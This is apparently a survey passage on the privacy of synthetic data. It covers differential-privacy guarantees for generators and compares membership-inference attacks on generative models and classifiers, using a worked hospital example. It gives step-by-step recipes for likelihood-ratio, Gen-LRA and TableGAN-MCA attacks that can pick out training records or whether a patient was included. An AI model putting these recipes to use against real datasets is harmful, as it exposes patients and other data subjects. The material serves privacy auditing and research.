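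The analysis also shows that the last few denoising steps account for most of the privacy loss. If the holder stopped earlier and released records that were still noisy, δ for one record would fall roughly as 1/m² instead of 1/m. With m = 10,000 patients, that would be one in a hundred million instead of one in ten thousand, ignoring constants. But the released records would be of little use if they were mostly noise.

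A more recent approach starts from the sampling noise. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) notes that diffusion models for continuous data add Gaussian noise at each sampling step, and that adding such noise is also a standard way to achieve differential privacy. It uses this connection to track privacy loss during sampling. It adds that the usual training methods are not differentially private, because one extreme outlier can dominate a parameter update.

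Wei and colleagues calculate a separate bound for each record by comparing the training table with the same table minus that record. A record with few similar records gets a larger δ. They suggest that data holders use the δ values to find sensitive records and perhaps remove them before training. In their tests, removing some of the most sensitive records sometimes improved classifiers trained on the synthetic data, probably because those records were outliers. A hospital studying rare diseases would need to keep such records. The δ values also have to stay secret, because they depend on the real data.

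### A limit on membership inference

Lin and colleagues' other main result, on membership inference, is more encouraging. They consider an attacker who can draw unlimited samples from the generator and so learns its distribution exactly. The attacker then receives one record, either a random training record or a fresh one from the population, and has to say which it is.

Under an assumption about training, they show that the training records look to this attacker just like samples from the generator. The attacker's task is therefore to tell the generator's distribution from the population's. How well anyone can do this depends on the total variation distance d, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If malaria makes up 3% of the generator's output and 1% of the population, for instance, d is at least 0.02. For every attack,

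true positive rate ≤ min(1, false positive rate + d)

AUC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

| Distance d | Highest AUC | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 50.1% |

Unlike the first theorem's guarantee, this one does not weaken as the holder releases more records, because the attacker already has as many as they want. It also applies to any kind of generator, not just GANs.

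But an attack with a low AUC can still be serious. At d = 0.1, the limit allows an attack that identifies 10% of the members with no false alarms, which would meet even the strict standard for reliability that Jebreel and colleagues set. Lin and colleagues show that such an attack exists for some pairs of distributions, in which a tenth of the generator's output consists of records that never occur in the population.

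For GANs, they also prove a limit on d that shrinks as m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training records. Since 16^(−1/4) is 1/2, the hospital would need 16 times as many patients to halve the limit. To reduce it from 0.5 to 0.1, the hospital would need 5⁴ = 625 times as many, or 6.25 million instead of 10,000. This limit also leaves out errors from an imperfect network and imperfect training, which don't shrink as the data grows. The result supports the common finding that larger training sets make GANs harder to attack, but a hospital can't use it to calculate its own risk.

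Lin and colleagues think the assumption about training is "unlikely to strictly hold in practice". The assumption is that the trained parameters are a random draw in which each setting's probability falls exponentially with its total error on the training records. Real training instead starts from random parameters and moves step by step towards lower error. Without the assumption, training records may differ from the generator's other output in ways an attacker can use, and the limit no longer follows.

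### The average record and the outlier

The limit would not protect patient 8 even if the assumption held. It applies to a training record chosen at random, and in a hospital of 10,000 patients, patient 8 is chosen only once in 10,000 times. Suppose an attack always identifies patient 8 as a member, never flags a non-member, and reveals nothing about anybody else. Its true positive rate is 0.01%, well within the limit for d = 0.1. That limit would allow 1,000 of the 10,000 patients to be completely exposed.

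A theorem about one person has to keep that person's record fixed. *Membership Inference Attacks and Differential Privacy* (Arroyo Galende, Apellániz and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing the probability that the generator gives to a record by the probability that a reference model gives to it. If the reference model is the same generator trained without that record, the logarithm of this ratio serves as the ε of differential privacy for that person.

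If the generator draws each column independently from the table of eight patients, it produces patient 5's row with a probability of 3/8 × 1/2 × 3/8, or about 7.0%. Without patient 5 in the table, the probability is 2/7 × 3/7 × 2/7, or about 3.5%. The ratio is about 2, which corresponds to an ε of 0.7. Patient 8's row has a probability of 1/128 with patient 8 in the table and zero without, so the ratio and ε are both infinite.

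Arroyo Galende and colleagues took the largest value over all the records in a simulated dataset and found that it rose as the generator overfitted more. This is a useful measurement, but it isn't a differential privacy guarantee, because the definition covers every possible table and they calculated the ratio for only one.

The same dependence on the individual record appears in linear regression, a discriminative model simple enough to analyse exactly. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives how much better the model fits a record when trained on it. To a first approximation, this gap depends on how unusual the record's inputs are (its leverage) and how far its true label lies from the underlying trend. Records unusual in both ways are the most exposed. An average over the whole dataset hides both quantities.

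### A generator with one parameter

Much stronger guarantees are possible if the generator learns very little. Neunhoeffer, Latner and Drechsler studied perhaps the simplest case in *On the Formal Privacy Guarantees of Synthetic Data*, where the real data is a single column of numbers. The data holder computes the average and draws synthetic values from a bell curve with that mean and an already public variance σ².

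No one adds noise on purpose, but drawing from the bell curve has the same effect. One synthetic value is the true average plus Gaussian noise, which is a standard differentially private way to publish an average. If the holder first clips every real value to between −c and c, the privacy loss is

ρ = 2nc² / (m²σ²)

where ρ belongs to a variant of differential privacy and converts to the usual ε and δ. The loss grows with the number of synthetic values, but it falls with the square of the number of real ones.

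Their example uses 1,000 real values, clipped at 4, and the variance is 1. The holder can release 15,625 synthetic values with ρ = 0.5, which gives an ε of about 5.8 at δ = one in a million. Releasing only 1,000 values lowers ε to about 1.4. Lin and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee for a synthetic file as large as the real one.

The guarantee depends on conditions that real tables rarely meet. Without clipping, one huge value could move the average by any amount, and the only private option would be to release nothing. If the variance is zero, the first synthetic value reveals the average exactly. For example, in a column that records malaria as 1 and everything else as 0, the variance is zero unless patient 8 is in the table.

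The variance usually has to come from the real data as well. Neunhoeffer and colleagues show that a guarantee is still possible, but its strength depends on the real data, so the holder can't publish how strong it is without leaking some information about that data. Their results cover only a single column, and they expect realistic tables to be much harder.

### Releasing samples instead of the model

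If the holder does add noise to the generator's parameters, the parameters have a differential privacy guarantee that also covers the synthetic data. Keeping the parameters secret and releasing only samples may give further protection, an effect called privacy amplification.

In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) showed that when linear regression is used as a generator, what can be proved about the privacy of its samples depends on who chooses the seed. The seed is a list of w random numbers, which the model multiplies by a table of noisy parameters to produce a synthetic record.

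If the attacker chooses the seed, there is no privacy amplification in the worst case. An attacker who sets one number in the seed to 1 and the rest to 0 can read off the parameters for that position, and can repeat this for every other position. One query may be enough if the attacker knows in which direction patient 8's record would shift the parameters. A seed that points in the same direction produces a record containing the full shift, with no more noise than the parameters already had. Pierquin and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of tables, this synthetic record reveals as much about patient 8 as the whole model would. The proof covers only linear models. They consider the result relevant to services that let customers query a generator, but whether it applies to a particular service depends on how much control customers have over the input.

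If the seed is random and hidden, the attacker can no longer choose it to target Patient 8. Patient 8's effect is multiplied by random numbers that are negative as often as positive, so it no longer shifts the output in a known direction. It only slightly changes how spread out the output is, which is much harder to detect. For a synthetic record with one column, the privacy loss is roughly 1/(2w) of the loss from releasing the model. With w = 1,000, one record would leak about 1/2,000 as much as the model, and 100 records about 1/20 as much.

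These fractions are estimates because they treat the output as exactly Gaussian, which is only approximately true, and the proof doesn't quantify the error. The approximation also fails when the number of records is large compared with w. Even then, the privacy loss can't exceed that of releasing the model, so a holder who publishes too many records still has the original guarantee. Pierquin and colleagues describe the practical impact as limited.

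### Unlimited synthetic records

*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for linear generators, the benefit remains no matter how many records the holder releases. Even with infinitely many samples, an attacker can learn only the generator's distribution, and many different sets of parameters produce the same distribution. The attacker therefore can't tell which set the generator has, and some of the information about patient 8 stays hidden.

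When one record has only a small effect on the parameters, the privacy loss from unlimited samples is at most about

2R² / (2R² + w − 1)

of the loss from releasing the model. R is the size of the parameters before the noise, measured in units of the noise.

| Size of parameters (R) | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 96% | 67% |

The benefit is large when the model has many random inputs and its parameters are small compared with the noise. Pierquin and colleagues prove that there is no benefit in the worst case if the parameters can be arbitrarily large, so the holder has to limit the parameters' size, for example by clipping them during training. The paper also has a general bound for records with a larger effect, but it is looser.

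This result differs from the n/m rate, under which the guarantee disappears as n grows, because the parameters are noisy. In the proof for ordinary GANs, each table leads to one trained generator, and an attacker with enough samples can distinguish any two generators whose distributions differ. With noisy parameters, either table could have led to the same generator, so an attacker who knows the generator's distribution perfectly may still not know which table it came from. As the noise approaches zero, R grows and the amplification vanishes, while the privacy loss from releasing the model itself goes to infinity. A generator trained without added noise therefore has no guarantee to amplify. Ordinary training has some randomness, such as the network's starting values, but it isn't counted as protection in any of these proofs.

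Nobody has yet proved the result for neural networks, but there is some evidence that they behave similarly. Pierquin and colleagues trained small variational autoencoders with differential privacy on a pair of worst-case tables and attacked their synthetic data, using 3,000 shadow models to train the attack. The AUC rose at first as the number of synthetic records grew, then quickly levelled off. The plateau was lower when the autoencoder compressed records into more numbers, which correspond to w. The plateau is unlikely to reflect a weak attack, because there were only eight possible records and the attacker could estimate the whole distribution well. Pierquin and colleagues did not limit the size of the parameters in these runs. For a linear model without such a limit, the theory would still predict a plateau, but it could not guarantee in advance that the plateau lies below the loss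 from releasing the model.

*Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access* (2026) reaches a compatible result for neural generators with differentially private training. It estimates how well an attacker could detect one record using only the synthetic output. Detection becomes harder with more training data and more random inputs, and repeated releases help the attacker less than proportionally. These estimates don't change the formal ε. They apply only while the attacker's access is limited to synthetic output, so anyone who later publishes the model can rely only on the guarantee from training.

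## Whether generative models leak less than classifiers

A hospital can't tell from the weak privacy guarantees of ordinary generators whether releasing a classifier would be safer. Comparing the two requires experiments, but few attack both kinds of model on the same data, and the existing evidence doesn't support a general ranking. The results depend far more on the attacker's access, the degree of overfitting and the number of training records than on whether the model produces records or labels.

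### How attacks on classifiers use confidence

A classifier tends to give the true label a higher probability on its training records than on others. The shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues learns this pattern from copies of the classifier. The simple loss attack, which Carlini and colleagues criticised, needs no copies. It predicts that a record was in the training data whenever the classifier gives the record's true label a probability above a threshold.

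The loss attack confuses members with easy records. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives the true diagnosis a probability of 90% for both patient 3 and patient 5. Patient 5 is a non-smoker in their 30s with a fracture, like patient 6, so any good classifier would be confident. Patient 3 is a smoker in their 60s with heart disease, while the other two smokers in their 60s have lung disease. A classifier trained without patient 3 would probably expect lung disease, so the 90% suggests that patient 3 was in the training data.

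The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues corrects for this:

1. Train many shadow classifiers, some with the target's record and some without.
2. Note the probability p that each one gives to the true label, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from classifiers trained with the record, and another to the rest.
4. Convert the hospital's own probability in the same way, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

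Here is the result for the two patients if each curve has a standard deviation of 1:

| Patient | Typical probability with the record | Typical probability without it | Likelihood ratio at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 27% | About 160 |
| 5 | 90% | 88% | About 1 |

The attack therefore singles out patient 3 and learns nothing about patient 5. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, use a cheaper version with one reference classifier trained on other people's records. Its score is

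log p_target − log p_reference

which is about 1.2 for patient 3 and 0.02 for patient 5.

### The argument that generators give no such signal

These methods all need the classifier's confidence. In *LOGAN*, Hayes and colleagues expected generators to be harder to attack because "there is no such signal" in them. A typical release does not include one, but training a generator usually involves some measure of how well it fits each record, and an attacker who can compute that measure can use it in place of confidence.

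| Generator | Substitute for confidence | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | The discriminator's score for the record | The discriminator |
| Variational autoencoder | How closely the decoder rebuilds the record | The encoder and decoder |
| Diffusion model | How well the network removes noise added to the record | The network |
| Language model | The probabilities of the record's tokens | The parameters, or a service that returns probabilities |

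*SoK*, a survey of synthetic images by Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists several attacks that use a diffusion model's error at each denoising step. Attacks on a language model can use its log-probability, which is almost the same quantity as in a classifier. Subtracting a reference model's log-probability gives the measure of memorization that Morris and colleagues use, and the one-reference attack on classifiers uses the same subtraction.

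The argument is about what a model's holder releases. The holder of a generative model can publish samples and withhold the discriminator or the token probabilities. Withholding a classifier's confidence scores is harder because users often want them.

### The first attacks on generators

Hayes and colleagues' experiments show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's access to the model. They trained GANs on a random tenth of each of two image collections, one of 13,233 face photos and one of 60,000 small pictures of everyday objects. They also trained a GAN on the scans in a retina collection that showed moderate to severe diabetic eye disease, about a fifth of the total.

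In the white-box attack, the attacker gives every candidate image to the GAN's own discriminator and names the highest-scoring ones as members. The attacker knows how many members there are and names exactly that many. In the black-box attack, the attacker has no discriminator, so they train a new GAN on images from the target and use the new GAN's discriminator instead. These are the shares of members found with DCGAN, an early GAN for images, as the target:

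| Attack | Faces | Objects | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Black-box, attacker already knows some members or non-members | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Black-box, no side information | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The white-box scores are weaker evidence against generators than they appear, because the attack targets the discriminator, which is itself a discriminative model. A perfect attack on the discriminator shows that GAN training produces a network that leaks information about the training data, but not that the generator leaks as much.

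A black-box score of 40% on faces means that the attacker identified 1,323 photos as training data and was right about 530 or so of them. The other 790 or so were false positives, a rate of nearly 7%. On the retina scans, the attack without side information did barely better than guessing.

On images of objects, the white-box attack found only 19% of the training members of BEGAN, a later GAN. Hayes and colleagues take this as evidence that a model that generalizes well is also more private. But the same attack found 62% of BEGAN's members on faces, so the model's design alone does not explain the lower figure on objects.

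### Samples compared with the model itself

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, tested two levels of attacker access on the same generators. For an attacker with only samples, they generated up to a million images and counted how many were very close to each candidate. For an attacker with access to a variational autoencoder itself, they had the model rebuild each candidate many times and measured the average error. They tested equal numbers of training-set members and non-members, so random guessing would score 50%.

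| Target, trained on 10% of the object pictures | Samples only | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 51% | 98% |
| Variational autoencoder | 52% | 99% |

For the GAN, "with the model" again means using the discriminator. The samples were too blurry for anyone to identify the objects in them, yet the models had stored enough information to identify nearly every training picture. Poor samples therefore don't show that a model is safe to publish.

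Even a weak signal from a model's samples can reveal whether a group of records was in the training data. Hilprecht and colleagues imagined a regulator who has two sets of 100 records and must tell which one came from the training data. On small pictures of clothing, an attack using a variational autoencoder's samples classified 54% of individual pictures correctly, but it picked the right set 90% of the time. Such an attack could reveal that a hospital's whole cohort was used to train someone else's generator, though it could not identify any individual patient.

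*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) added the levels of access between samples alone and the full model. Its attack looks for the generator's closest imitation of a candidate record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the imitation is close enough. An attacker who has only samples takes the nearest one. An attacker who can choose the generator's random input can search for a closer one, and an attacker who has the parameters can search much more efficiently.

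Some pictures are easy for any generator to imitate, just as some diagnoses are easy for any classifier. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the error of a reference generator trained on other data, the same correction as in the one-reference attack on classifiers. These are the AUCs against generators trained on 20,000 photos of celebrities:

| Attacker's access | PGGAN | DCGAN | GAN and autoencoder hybrid | Variational autoencoder |
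|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Choice of random input | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Generator's parameters | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Whole model | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The bottom row comes from the older attacks by Hayes, Hilprecht and their colleagues, which explains why more access sometimes gives a lower score. An attacker with the whole model could always use whichever attack scored higher. The figures also come from an easier version of the task, in which either all of a person's photos were in the training data or none were.

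When the attacker had only samples, all four generators were nearly safe on average. With access to the parameters, the attacker reached an AUC of 0.55 to 0.94, depending on the generator. Chen and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' high scores to their training objective, which directly rewards reconstructing the training records. Hilprecht and colleagues also found autoencoders easier to attack than GANs, even with only samples.

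Chen and colleagues point out that access to a model's parameters matters less for classifiers than for generators. They cite earlier work showing that attacks that only query a classifier do almost as well as attacks that use its parameters, since the probabilities it returns already contain most of the signal. The holder of a generator therefore has something to gain from keeping the model private. They also note that developers normally discard the discriminator after training, so the most successful attacks on GANs are unrealistic unless someone publishes or steals the complete model.

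### Training-set size and overfitting

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of training records. These are their AUCs for a GAN trained on intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, the same source that Choi and colleagues used for medGAN:

| Patients in the training data | Samples only | Generator's parameters | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
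| 4,096 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 8,192 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

With 512 patients, the samples alone revealed most of them, so the attacker hardly needed the model. With 8,192, neither the samples nor the generator's parameters revealed much on average, but the discriminator still separated members from non-members almost perfectly.

This is one of the closest comparisons between a generative and a discriminative network, since both came from the same training run on the same patients. The generative network leaked far less at the largest size. But a discriminator is trained to recognise real records, so it probably leaks more than a classifier that predicts a diagnosis.

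Hayes and colleagues also found that their white-box attack worked equally well at every training-set size. Their black-box attack gained less over guessing as the training set grew, partly because guessing itself became more accurate. When 90% of the candidates are members of the training set, guessing is right 90% of the time, so an attack can improve on it by at most 10 percentage points.

Leakage also depends on how long a model trains. Hayes and colleagues' combination of DCGAN and a variational autoencoder leaked little about the object pictures for its first 250 passes through the data, but by 400 passes the white-box attack found 80% of members. Hilprecht and colleagues reduced leakage by raising the dropout rate, the share of network connections switched off at random during training. In an autoencoder for handwritten digits, this lowered the accuracy of their reconstruction attack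 from 70% to 54% but made the digits blurrier.

Classifiers respond in a similar way, sometimes with a smaller loss of performance. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues attacked a classifier of shoppers' purchase records. With ordinary training, the classifier was 87.5% accurate on new records and the attack had an AUC of 0.57. Adding dropout and a penalty on large parameters lowered the AUC to 0.52 and the accuracy only to 87.1%. On the object pictures that Hayes and colleagues had used, the attack had an AUC of 0.60 against a classifier with 770,000 parameters and 0.64 against one with 11 million.

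Comparing an overfitted classifier with a well-regularized generator, or the reverse, therefore mostly measures the difference in training. Even good training doesn't protect everyone. Khalil and colleagues found that the records still exposed in classifiers with little overfitting were often outliers within their own class, such as an unusual picture of a cat. Patient 3 is a similar outlier among the smokers in their 60s.

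### A score of 0.99 that mostly measures something else

Recent attacks on generators can look much stronger than early ones. In *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) attacked many kinds of image generator using only their output. They trained an ordinary image classifier to tell the target's generated images from real images in another dataset, then used it to judge whether other real images had been in the target's training data. Against diffusion models trained on celebrity photos, the attack's AUC was above 0.99.

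But the non-members in that test came from a different collection of face photos, so the attack could score well by recognising a photo's collection from differences in, say, cropping or lighting. When Zhang and colleagues took the non-members from the same celebrity collection as the members, the AUC fell to about 0.54.

One defense of the original test is that companies usually train on everything they have, leaving no unused photos from the same collection. The attack is therefore useful to an artist who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular collection, but much less useful for finding out which of a hospital's patients were in the training data.

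A rival attack used the diffusion model's denoising error, but this signal was weak, and the attack scored only about 0.52 on the same-collection test. Yao and colleagues' 2025 white-box attack on diffusion models for tabular data was more successful.

### Recent attacks on classifiers

Attacks on classifiers have also improved, partly because attackers choose their targets better. Hughes and colleagues studied safety classifiers, which AI companies use to flag harmful requests or users in distress. Their training data can include real conversations about self-harm, so the fact that a conversation was in the data may itself be sensitive.

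They reasoned that a classifier that makes a confident prediction on a hard case may have memorized it. They trained a separate classifier on other conversations, used it to find the candidates whose correct label was hardest to predict, and ran the one-reference attack on those. Against a classifier for users who may need emotional support, the attack found 19% of the members among the selected distressed conversations at a false positive rate of 5%, which was 3.5 times the share it found without the selection.

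If half of the candidates are members, about 79% of those the attacker flags as members would be, but if only one in a hundred is, that share falls to about 4%. The result is a serious warning about the risk to people with unusual or ambiguous conversations, but an outsider couldn't use the attack to search the general population for users in distress.

These safety classifiers were fine-tuned language models, mostly from Meta's Llama family. The same network can therefore be a generator or a classifier, depending on how its owner trains and uses it, which makes a general ranking of the two types even harder to defend.

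### Images and classifiers from the same data

Chung and colleagues come closest to the comparison a data holder needs. They used the same real images to produce synthetic images with several generators and to train an ordinary classifier. They did this with 2,000 celebrity photos and, separately, with 924 pictures of skin cancers. For each release, they measured the share of members an attacker could find at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1%.

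The attack on synthetic images measures how similar a candidate is to the synthetic images closest to it. The attack on the classifier is the loss attack. In both, attackers set the threshold using some records whose membership they already know. The ranges cover five settings of each generator.

| Release | Celebrity photos | Skin cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the real images | 2.8% | 5.6% |
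| Images from a GAN | 3.4–4.5% | 2.8–3.2% |
| Images from a fine-tuned diffusion model (LoRA) | 7.3–8.7% | 7.8–9.8% |
| Images from a diffusion model trained from scratch | 8.9–25.2% | 4.3–6.5% |
| Images from a variational autoencoder | 11.0–26.7% | 5.2–10.1% |

All of these generators leaked more than the classifier on the celebrity photos, even though the attacker saw only the images they produced. On the skin cancer images, the GAN leaked less than the classifier, and the fine-tuned diffusion model leaked more. However, classifiers trained on the GAN's images were less accurate, at 66% to 69%, than the classifier trained on real images, at 73%.

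These differences are less certain than the percentages suggest. Each figure averages only two runs, and the gap between the classifier and the GAN on celebrity photos is within the variation between runs. The loss attack is also a weak one at low false positive rates, as Carlini and colleagues showed, so a likelihood-ratio attack might find more of the classifier's members. (Many of the AUCs in the paper are identical for the two datasets to three decimal places, presumably through a copying error, so the true positive rates are the safer figures to use.)

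One result from the diffusion model trained from scratch supports the argument from one-to-one correspondence. The model could start from a real image with an adjustable amount of noise added. On the celebrity photos, the attacker found 25.2% of members at the lowest noise setting and 8.9% at the highest, where little or nothing of the original image should remain. The runs varied widely, but images made from particular real ones leaked more, as the argument predicts.

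Chung and colleagues also tested classifiers trained only on synthetic images. They concluded that whether it is safer to release the images or the classifier depends on the dataset. For chest X-rays made with the fine-tuned diffusion model, the attack on the images found 15.3% of members, and the attack on a classifier trained on those images found 40.6%. They suggest that releasing the images may be preferable in such cases.

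That conclusion doesn't follow. Anyone who receives the labelled images can train the same kind of classifier on them and attack it, so the images must expose at least roughly as many people as the classifier does. The 15.3% only shows that the attack on the images was weak.

The same reasoning supports releasing the classifier alone, because it can't reveal more about the real patients than the generated images it was trained on. But the measured benefit over training on real data was small. On the skin cancers, a classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's images was right 74.0% of the time and exposed 4.4% of members, compared with 73.4% and 5.6% for one trained on real images. Chung and colleagues call this significantly better privacy, but the difference is again within the variation between runs.

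### What each kind of model has to learn

Model type makes a difference in principle. A classifier learns how common each diagnosis is among similar patients, while a generator also learns how common those patients are. Anyone with a generator's exact probabilities can calculate the matching classifier's by division, but the classifier's probabilities aren't enough to calculate the generator's.

An exact generator therefore reveals everything the matching classifier does and more, but practical generators are not exact. The following table gives the probability that each generator assigns to a patient's row and that the classifier assigns to the patient's diagnosis, first with the patient in the training data and then without.

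| Patient | Exact generator | Generator that draws each column independently | Exact classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% → 0% | 6.3% → 2.6% | 33% → 0% |
| 5 | 25% → 14% | 7.0% → 3.5% | 100% → 100% |

The exact classifier reveals nothing about patient 5, because patient 6 has the same age group, smoking habit and diagnosis. Both generators reveal something about patient 5, because removing one of two identical rows makes that row less common. The crude generator is the safest of the three for patient 3, because it never learned which diagnoses go with which patients. The exact classifier fully exposes patient 3 to an attacker who knows the other seven records. Even when an attacker has full access to the models, which one is safer can depend on the patient.

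## What an attacker can learn from synthetic records alone

Synthetic data is most likely to protect people when the holder publishes a single synthetic table and keeps the generator private. The attacker then cannot use a discriminator, measure denoising error or request more records. Using samples alone, early attacks on image generators did little better than guessing, and Stadler and colleagues' attack worked only on outliers. Later attacks extract more information from such a table, mostly by comparing it with something else, such as real records from the same population.

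### Comparing synthetic data with the population

An attacker with only a synthetic table might guess that someone was in the training data if many synthetic records resemble theirs. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, point out that many earlier attacks did some version of this, and that it confuses common records with members. Their own attack, DOMIAS, scores a record x by

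p_synthetic(x) / p_population(x)

where each p is a density, meaning roughly the share of records that fall close to x. The attacker estimates the second density from a reference set of real records collected elsewhere.

Suppose a hospital publishes 1,000 synthetic records with one column, the length of each patient's stay, and the attacker has 1,000 real stays from other hospitals.

| Length of stay | Synthetic records | Reference records | Ratio |
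|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| 13 days | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 14 days | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 50 days | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The synthetic data has local peaks at stays of 14 and 50 days, and either could come from overfitting. The reference data also has the 14-day peak, perhaps because a common treatment takes two weeks. It has almost no records at 50 days, so the generator probably overfit to a patient in its training data who stayed that long. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) explains DOMIAS in the same way, and notes that overfitting is harder to detect without the reference data.

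The ratio also doesn't depend on how the hospital records the column. If the hospital published the logarithm of each stay, long stays would be squeezed together, and each density would be multiplied by the length of stay, giving 500 at 50 days and 450 at 3 days. An attacker who looked only at the synthetic density would switch from thinking the 3-day patient was the likelier member to thinking the 50-day patient was. The ratio would still be 10, because the conversion multiplies the ratio's numerator and denominator by the same factor.

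van Breugel and colleagues tested DOMIAS on a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, using a variational autoencoder as the generator. Half of the test records were members. Among the fifth of records with the highest scores, 86% were members, compared with 51% to 75% for earlier attacks. This means that the attack found about a third of the members at a false positive rate of 5.5%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 6% of its accusations would be right.

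The DOMIAS attack was more accurate on a small group of patients who took a particular kind of blood-pressure drug than on patients overall. Most earlier attacks had made this group look safer than average, because few synthetic records resemble an unusual patient.

Most of the improvement came from using reference data, and even a little of it helped. On a table of Californian housing data, van Breugel and colleagues gave the attacker no real records, only the mean and standard deviation of one column, median income, and the attack still worked better than with the synthetic data alone. Attackers can often find such statistics in official publications.

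A high ratio can also reflect a real difference between the training and reference populations rather than overfitting. If the hospital has a burns unit, its patients stay longer than patients elsewhere, and a good generator should reproduce that. A patient from another hospital who stayed 50 days would then also get a ratio of 10. In van Breugel and colleagues' tests, DOMIAS became less accurate as the reference population differed more from the training population, but it still beat the version without reference data when the difference was small or moderate.

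### Pooling evidence from nearby records

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, object that DOMIAS only finds places where synthetic records are too common, and doesn't test whether the target's record caused the excess. Their attack, Gen-LRA, measures how much the target's record would help to explain the synthetic records around it:

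1. Fit a smooth density curve to the reference data.
2. Add the target's record to the reference data and fit the curve again.
3. Find the ten synthetic records closest to the target.
4. For each of the ten, subtract the log of its density under the first curve from the log of its density under the second, and add up the results.

Here are the scores for three targets in the hospital example, computed from simple counts instead of smooth curves. No synthetic patient stayed longer than 50 days, so the synthetic records nearest to the 70-day target are the ten with 50-day stays.

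| Target's stay | Density at the nearest synthetic records, before and after adding the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 150/1,000 → 151/1,001 | 0.06 |
| 50 days | 1/1,000 → 2/1,001 | 6.9 |
| 70 days | 1/1,000 → 1/1,001 | −0.01 |

Using ten neighbours helps when a generator produces several rough imitations of a record and no close copy. Ward and colleagues simulated this with 500 training records of 40 columns, where each column had a standard deviation of 1. Half of the synthetic records were training records with added noise. When the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.7, measuring the distance to the closest synthetic record worked as well as Gen-LRA. Between 0.7 and 1.5, Gen-LRA did best and the simpler attacks became much less effective. Above 1.5, no attack worked, but the noise was larger than the differences between people, so the data would have been little use.

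The objection to DOMIAS seems overstated. Ward and colleagues' own analysis shows that Gen-LRA's score is approximately a sum of density ratios around the target, so it has the same weakness. A 50-day patient from another hospital would also score 6.9 if the excess came from a burns unit. Gen-LRA's advantage is that it pools evidence from more records.

They compared nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets, made from 35 tables with nine generators. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6% of the datasets, and the next best attack on 16.0%. But none of the attacks was very successful on average, even on the 100 datasets where each measure was highest:

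| Attack | AUC | Members found with no false alarms | Members found at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | 0.589 | 5.1% | 21.1% |
| Distance to closest synthetic record | 0.579 | 2.9% | 17.5% |
| DOMIAS | 0.546 | 2.4% | 14.0% |

This is some of the best evidence that measured risk is usually low, since it covers many datasets and these are the worst of them. However, the targets were random records, so the averages are weak evidence about outliers. The generators whose data was most useful also tended to leak the most, so the low average partly reflects generators that a data holder might not choose. Of the 100 datasets with the highest AUC, 42 came from RealTabFormer, a language model for tables that often produces near-copies of its training records.

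### Rows that appear in both tables

DOMIAS and Gen-LRA both start with a target's record. In *TableGAN-MCA*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2021) tried to recover training records without a target or any real data. Their attack relies on synthetic tables often containing rows identical to real ones, which they call collisions. They trained a GAN on 31,655 people from the Adult census table, after grouping some numerical values into categories, and generated the same number of synthetic rows. About 17% of the synthetic rows matched a real one.

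The attacker doesn't know which rows these are, but repetition is a good clue. About 96% of the synthetic rows that appeared more than three times matched a real row, while about 91% of those that appeared once did not. The attack learns this pattern from a second GAN:

1. Count how often each row appears in the published table.
2. Train a shadow GAN on the published table and sample rows from it.
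3. Label each shadow row by whether it also appears in the published table, which the attacker can check.
4. Train a classifier to predict this label from the row's values and its count among the shadow rows.
5. Apply the classifier to the published rows to predict which ones also appear in the hidden real table.

With the threshold set so that 80% of its predictions were correct, the attack recovered 1,931 training rows from the Adult data, or 6.1% of the total. It recovered 12.4% of a table of 3,694 criminal defendants and 3.0% of a table of law-school applicants.

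Hu and colleagues attacked three GANs and a variational autoencoder, but not Park and colleagues' table-GAN, despite the attack's name. They also ran Park and colleagues' membership attack against one of these GANs, and it was right only 50% to 51% of the time, even with direct access to the discriminator. So a generator can resist a membership attack and still output many real rows that an attacker can pick out.

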